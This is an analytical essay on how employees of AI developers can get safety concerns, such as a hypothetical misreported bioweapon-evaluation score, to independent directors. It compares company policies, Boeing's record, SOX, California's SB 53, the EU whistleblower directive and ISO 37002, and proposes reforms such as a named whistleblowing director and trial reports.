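ISO based the standard on trust, impartiality and protection. These principles are supposed to guide four steps: receiving reports, assessing them, addressing them and concluding the cases. If a developer followed these steps, the researcher could submit the complaint about the biological tests on paper, by voice or online, with or without giving a name. Staff would then assess how likely and how severe the harm was, so they could put a report about an imminent launch ahead of one about an expense claim.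 They would also assess the risk of retaliation at this stage, which would give the company a chance to prevent it. The directive, by contrast, mainly forbids retaliation and provides remedies afterwards. Addressing the report means investigating the tests while protecting both the researcher and the people whose work is in question. Concluding the case is a separate step, which makes it harder for the company to drop a report without a decision.

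The standard's definition of wrongdoing suits AI safety unusually well. In the final draft, ISO defined wrongdoing as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm", including a risk to public health and safety, and specified that the harm may be in the future. The shallow tests would qualify even if they broke no law or company rule. The reporter must reasonably believe the information is true, but does not have to predict 50 deaths, as SB 53 would require for a report of catastrophic danger, or identify an article of the AI Act.

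ISO also gives directors a part in the system. The final draft uses "governing body" for the people ultimately accountable for an organisation, such as a board, its committees or trustees. ISO gives this body its own clause on leadership and commitment, separate from the one for top management, and involves both in assigning responsibilities. ISO assumes that every organisation has one governing body, but OpenAI has two boards, and a separate trust elects the majority of Anthropic's board. A company with either structure would need to decide which body should oversee the reporting system.

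The whistleblowing management function is ISO's term for the person or team with the responsibility and authority to run the system day to day. At OpenAI this would be Compliance. To handle reports about the chief executive impartially, the team must be able to speak to directors without asking the chief executive first, and a company that takes the standard seriously should put this in writing. This would not by itself give employees direct access to directors.

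### No right to reach an independent director

A European company could comply with the directive by choosing either an independent director or a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive as its impartial recipient, since no article defines "impartial" or requires the recipient to be independent of management. The directive also doesn't require a company to show its directors the reports it receives, or even to tell them how many there were. SB 53 is stronger on this point, despite its quarterly delay. The directive treats board members as potential whistleblowers, so a non-executive director who reported a breach to an authority would have the same protection as an engineer.

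An employee who e-mails a director without using the official channel takes a legal risk. The directive defines internal reporting broadly, as communication within a legal entity, but it protects people who follow its rules on internal channels. It is unclear whether a court would accept that a message to a director qualifies. An employee of an American company's Dublin subsidiary who wrote to a director of the parent would be in a weaker position, because that director belongs to a different legal entity. Naming the director as a recipient of reports to the parent's central hotline would remove most of the doubt.

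ISO 37002 cannot fill the gap, because it is only guidance and gives employees no rights. The OECD recommends confidential access to an independent board member, which is closer to what the researcher needs but isn't binding either. European law does give the researcher an unconditional choice between the company's channel and a public authority. If the only internal recipient is a manager the researcher distrusts, the researcher can write to the AI Office the same day, and the directors may first hear about the tests from a regulator.

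## The routes compared and what makes one credible

Under the published rules, no employee of a leading AI developer can be sure that an independent director will read a complaint about the chief executive before a model goes on sale. The routes fail to guarantee this at different stages.

| Route | First recipient | Subjects | If an executive is the one accused | Protection for the reporter | What the final recipient can do | Evidence of use |
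|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–23 (nothing in writing) | Whichever director the employee knew | Anything | Informants hid their evidence from him | Secrecy | Dismiss the chief executive | Two top executives used it |
| OpenAI's policy, 2026 | Compliance | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Conflict check, no separate procedure | Retaliation ban, anonymous line | Safety committee can halt a release | No figures |
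| Anthropic's RSP channel, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or another executive | Possible breaches of the RSP | A board member receives reports about the RSO; no rule for the chief executive | Retaliation ban, anonymous line | Board can overrule management | Zero reports on sabotage risk in 2025 |
| Anthropic's trust | No published route | Unknown | Unknown | Legally unclear | Replace four of seven directors | None known |
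| Google | Managers or a helpline | Breaches of law, code or policy | Staff may write to the parent's Audit Committee about misconduct | Anonymous reports and letters | Parent's board can overrule Google | No figures |
| Meta's planned AI protocol | Internal governance and two AI managers | Breaches of its AI framework, catastrophic danger | No known rule | Anonymous reports | No director mentioned | Not yet running in 2026 |
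| xAI, 2025 | Managers, human resources, lawyers | Breaches of law | No known rule | Anonymous reports, no technical safeguard | No director mentioned | None |
| Boeing before the crashes | Managers | Aircraft safety | No known rule | Unknown | Directors never heard | Complaints stopped at management |
| Boeing by 2024 | Managers or an online portal | Aircraft safety | No known rule | Staff doubted it | A committee of directors oversees safety | Expert panel found distrust |
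| Sarbanes-Oxley | Company decides, under the audit committee's procedures | Accounting and auditing | Directors control the procedures | Anonymous and confidential reports | Directors can investigate | One in five companies sampled had an obstacle to reporting |
| California's SB 53 | Company decides | Catastrophic danger, breaches of the act | Company may withhold the report from the accused | Company must justify its action once the employee shows a link | Directors receive reports quarterly, with no duty to act | None yet |
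| EU directive | An "impartial" person or department | Breaches of EU law | Employee can go straight to an authority | Court presumes retaliation | No duty to inform directors | None known for AI |

Microsoft is absent because its arrangements for AI concerns are unclear.

The overseers with the most power seldom receive staff reports directly. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but Compliance decides which safety concerns it sees, and Anthropic's trustees have no published address for staff. Google has published an address where employees can complain to directors about misconduct by the chief executive, but it doesn't say who opens the mail. Anthropic is the only developer to give a figure for use, and that figure is zero.

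### A misreported result ten days before release

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the model completes 41 of 60 tasks. Ten days before the release, the evaluator reads the paper the chief executive relied on to approve the launch, which gives the number as 14. The evaluator remembers the chief executive discussing the correct figure a week earlier, and so files a report that day, even though the 14 could be a typing error.

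This complaint is easier to settle than one about shallow tests, because anyone with the test log can check the number in a few minutes. The hard part is getting the complaint to somebody who doesn't answer to the chief executive.

| Route | Who opens the report | When an independent director must hear of it | Before the launch on 21 January? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Compliance, if the evaluator uses the Integrity Line | No deadline in the policy | Only if Compliance escalates it |
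| Anthropic's RSP channel | The RSO or another executive, plus a board member if the report concerns the RSO's conduct | At the next quarterly update, or promptly once the company confirms a material safety risk | Only if the investigation is quick or the board member is independent |
| SB 53 minimum | Whoever the company chooses | At the next quarterly round, which could be 5 April | Not guaranteed |
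| EU directive minimum | An "impartial" person or department | Never | Not guaranteed |

At OpenAI, the wording of the report could determine which directors see it. If the evaluator accuses the chief executive of knowingly using a false figure, that is an allegation of misconduct, and OpenAI may notify the Audit Committee. If the evaluator reports a suspected error in the launch process, it looks more like a safety concern, which Compliance may send to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the launch. The more serious allegation could therefore miss the committee with that power and go to one better known for overseeing accounts. A careful evaluator would file both reports. Either way, Compliance has to decide whether to tell directors about an accusation against the chief executive.

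The evaluator could also refuse, without escalating, to sign any document that repeats the figure 14. Somebody would then have to ask why the signature was missing. Refusing would help only if the launch needed the evaluator's signature. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct, but the company could still argue that the mistake was innocent and that there was no misconduct to refuse.

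Under Anthropic's rules, a report that accuses only the chief executive goes to the RSO or another executive, and no rule requires a director to receive it. But the RSO also approves launch decisions, so the evaluator could truthfully add that the RSO had relied on the wrong figure. At least one recipient would then have to be a board member, though that could still be the chief executive himself or his sister, who chairs the board. If Anthropic chose an independent director, the report would arrive with ten days to spare. If not, the independent directors might have to wait for the quarterly update in early April, unless the investigators promptly checked the log and judged the risk material, which an honest investigator could do within a day.

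California's minimum would not get the report to directors any sooner. But the evaluator can write to the state's attorney general straight away, and OpenAI directs staff to the attorney general's hotline to report that the company has broken SB 53. A report of a false figure about weapons tests fits that law better than a complaint that the tests were weak, because a false statement about catastrophic risk can itself be a violation.

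European law might not give an evaluator in OpenAI's Paris office a more independent reader. OpenAI has designated Compliance as its "impartial function" under the EU directive, so the report could end up with the same team. The company would not owe the evaluator feedback until April, but the evaluator could instead write to the EU's AI Office on the first day.

At Google DeepMind, the evaluator could post a letter to Alphabet's Audit Committee on 11 January, but a director might not receive and read it before the launch.

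### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Most of what worried them was legal, so ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover it. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage in its case for a federal law.

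AI News' *AI pioneers turn whistleblowers demand safeguards* lists the signatories' four demands. They wanted companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses and retaliating over risk-related concerns, set up an anonymous reporting process, let staff criticise them publicly as long as trade secrets were protected, and not punish employees who shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The last demand depends on the second, because a company with a working reporting process would rarely have to decide whether an employee was right to go outside it.

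AIWI quotes their proposal for a "verifiably anonymous" process through which staff could report to the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The committee was one week old and included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so this was a weak answer to people who wanted to reach the board without going through him.

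Sending the same report to three recipients makes it hard for any of them to suppress it. In the example, the board would know on 11 January that a regulator also had the two figures, and a director who put the matter off until after the launch would have to explain the delay. But the company loses the chance to correct a typing error before a regulator hears of it. Giving the board a short head start, perhaps two working days when a launch is close, would mostly solve this problem.

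Lawmakers have since given staff a regulator to report to. Staff can write to California's attorney general or use the AI Office's anonymous tool, though many may not know it. One AI employee, in a survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Staff can report directly to the board only in narrow cases, such as letters to Alphabet's Audit Committee about misconduct by top executives, or reports about the conduct of Anthropic's RSO. Other safety concerns reach directors through escalation or a quarterly report, if at all. Staff still have no independent organisation to report to, and none of the developers has made anonymity verifiable. OpenAI assures staff that it cannot see the metadata of anonymous reports, which may well be true, but employees have to take the company's word for it. An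 outside security firm could inspect the system and publish its findings.

The usual objection to such a process is that it would leak trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues answer that an employee can often report a dangerous finding without describing the technique behind it, and that US trade secrets law already lets people disclose secrets in confidence to government officials or a lawyer. They campaign for whistleblowers, but their answer seems right for reports to regulators. The objection is even weaker for reports to a director, who is entitled to know the company's secrets. It is strongest for reports to the independent organisation, because the legal exception does not cover them and few employees would risk writing to such a body without permission after three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information.

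A company could give that permission in advance. Anthropic already lets outside reviewers read confidential versions of its Risk Reports under a duty of secrecy, and leaves them free to publish criticism, including concerns about its conduct during the review. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators too. If both companies go ahead, the independent organisation in the letter could work on site. The companies would only need to add a written rule letting any employee show these auditors a safety document.

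Companies that fear leaks have their own reason to want this. Another employee in the same survey thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but added, "I would prefer more direct and structured channels if they existed." That is one person's opinion, though others may well share it.

### Changes with evidence behind them

Good written rules are not enough. Boeing's procedures matched international standards by 2024, but its staff still feared retaliation. Legal remedies can also come very late. According to Wilson and colleagues, federal officials took nearly four years to investigate the retaliation complaint of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower.

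The evidence is better for letting staff report first to someone outside the chief executive's chain of command. At Boeing, complaints stayed with management and never reached directors. At OpenAI, directors acted only after hearing from insiders who had deliberately kept their evidence from the chief executive. However, both are cases where things went wrong. Problems that managers fix quietly don't lead to court opinions, so these cases probably make managers look worse than they are.

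The best argument against letting staff bypass their managers is that a manager usually knows the work, can act at once and may resent learning about a problem from a director. A direct route should therefore be narrow. It could cover complaints about the chief executive or their direct reports, plus serious safety concerns that management has already rejected or cannot resolve before a launch. Google's postal address shows that a company can accept complaints about senior executives directly and keep its management structure intact.

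Directors also need a way to check what they read. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had serious allegations and nobody they could safely ask to investigate them. Audit committee members in the experiment found anonymous allegations less credible and allotted less money to investigating them, which is another reason to have an investigator ready before a report arrives. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee can hire its own advisers. OpenAI's safety committee has no known oversight staff, so a lawyer and two or three technical people who worked only for the committee would make a large difference.

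They would also answer the objection that directors are not competent to judge a model evaluation. Most are not, and one who halted a launch because of a misunderstanding could cost the company a great deal and discredit the next person to raise an alarm. But many questions are simpler than they look, and a technical adviser with access to the test log could, for example, tell a director whether a score had been reported correctly.

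With such staff in place, ten days would be enough. If an independent director read the report on Tuesday 12 January, the committee's lawyer could order the company on Wednesday to preserve the test logs, and an adviser could compare them with the launch paper by Friday. The chief executive could give an explanation on Tuesday 19 January, which would leave two days to correct the paper or postpone the release.

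The chief executive's chance to answer matters because people can use a reporting route to fight a rival. Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year before he wrote his memo, and WilmerHale later faulted the directors for not letting Altman respond. An ambitious executive could send directors selected screenshots. The best defence is to secure the documents and then hear the chief executive, since a rival who wants the chief executive gone may still be right about the number. Complaints about character are harder to check because no log can establish whether someone is generally candid, so directors who receive one would do well to ask first for specific incidents.

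Anthropic's independence test for its outside reviewers would also be a good one for the committee's lawyer and advisers. The reviewing organisation and the people doing the review must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and those people must also have no family or other close personal relationship with anyone at the company. By that standard, neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei could review a Risk Report, yet either could be the board member who receives a complaint about the RSO. Anthropic could extend the test to that board member by adding one sentence.

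Trial reports have the most direct evidence in their favour. Soltes's enquiries exposed dead phone lines and bouncing e-mails that companies had apparently not noticed. An AI developer could find such faults in an afternoon. Testing whether the line works when the chief executive is accused, which Soltes didn't do, would take more care. The chair of the audit committee could commission an invented complaint like the evaluator's, tell nobody else, and time how long it takes to reach a director. Once the first recipient has decided where to send it, the chair should reveal the trial, before a false rumour about the chief executive spreads. A company couldn't do this often, because staff who have handled several drills may assume that a real report is another one.

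### Changes that rest mostly on argument

UK financial rules require certain firms to make a non-executive director responsible for whistleblowing, a role called the whistleblowers' champion. The argument for copying this at AI companies is that when a policy promises that concerns may reach "the board", every director can assume a colleague is dealing with them, which a single named director can't do. However, a director could be responsible for the reporting system without reading any reports, so a developer would also have to make this person the first recipient of complaints about the chief executive. In the worked example, that change alone would give the two figures to an independent director ten days before the launch, and no other proposal achieves as much for so little money.

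A named director would also see related reports together. After the Boeing whistleblower Joshua Dean died, ten more employees went public with concerns. Wilson and colleagues point out that each had seen hazards but did not know about the others, and argue that Boeing would have found it harder to dismiss them as a group. It is uncertain whether a single recipient would have connected their reports, but someone who saw only one of them could not have.

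A narrow scope prevents most of the e-mail that might otherwise overwhelm this director, because few complaints are likely to concern the chief executive or a launch next week. The committee's staff could read everything else and keep a list, with the original text, that the director can open at any time. If the director still received more than one person could handle, that would be important information for the board about the company.

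An internal audit team that reports to the board, as Schuett proposes, doesn't depend on a brave employee to find problems. Auditors who routinely compared launch papers with test logs would have found the discrepancy even if the evaluator had said nothing, and their questions would not have exposed anyone. Anthropic's yearly outside review might miss the discrepancy, because a reviewer who checks only procedure could confirm that the right people had approved the paper without checking whether the number in it was correct. The case for internal audit at AI developers is strong in theory but untested, and auditors who depend on the chief executive for promotion would be little better than Compliance.

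Directors could also meet safety staff regularly with no executives in the room. The best evidence for this is anecdotal. A hallway conversation alerted OpenAI's directors to the GPT-4 tests in India. Scheduled meetings would make directors less dependent on chance. Inviting staff by rota would also protect them, since nobody could infer anything from a researcher's presence. Managers might reasonably object to hearing about their team's problems second-hand, so directors should normally pass on what they hear, without names. The directors should choose whom to meet, because an executive who draws up the list could leave out the evaluator. Some conversations should also be one to one, because a junior researcher is unlikely to accuse the chief executive in front of colleagues.

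The case for publishing usage figures also rests on argument, although other companies have shown that it is feasible. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Some AI developers do not publish even the policy itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was not public because it applied only to xAI employees. By that reasoning, no company would publish a staff policy, and job applicants could not compare them.

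The numbers would need careful reading. AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells compliance software. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct had uncovered over 80% of the losses through their whistleblowing channels. That percentage leaves out losses the companies never found, and AI developers' figures would likewise leave out dangers nobody reported. A small company might also reveal who made a report by publishing a single complaint about biological testing, so it should group the subjects broadly and publish only once a year.

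The most useful figure would be the number of days between an employee filing a serious safety report and an independent director reading it. AIWI's examples don't include this figure. A developer could publish the median and the longest wait without revealing anything about the reports. Anyone could then compare these waits with the time the company usually takes to launch a model.

A route's reliability also depends on how its rules can be changed. OpenAI's 2024 ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters is missing from the 2026 revision. Anthropic put five versions of its RSP into effect between February and July 2026, and published a new reporting policy in March. It announces these changes, and some of them helped staff, but an employee who read the rules in January could easily be relying on outdated ones by summer. Under the July version, Anthropic's chief executive and RSO propose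 changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. These two officers are also the people a report about a launch is most likely to concern. Requiring separate approval from the independent directors for any change to the reporting rules would stop either officer from weakening the route while someone was using it.
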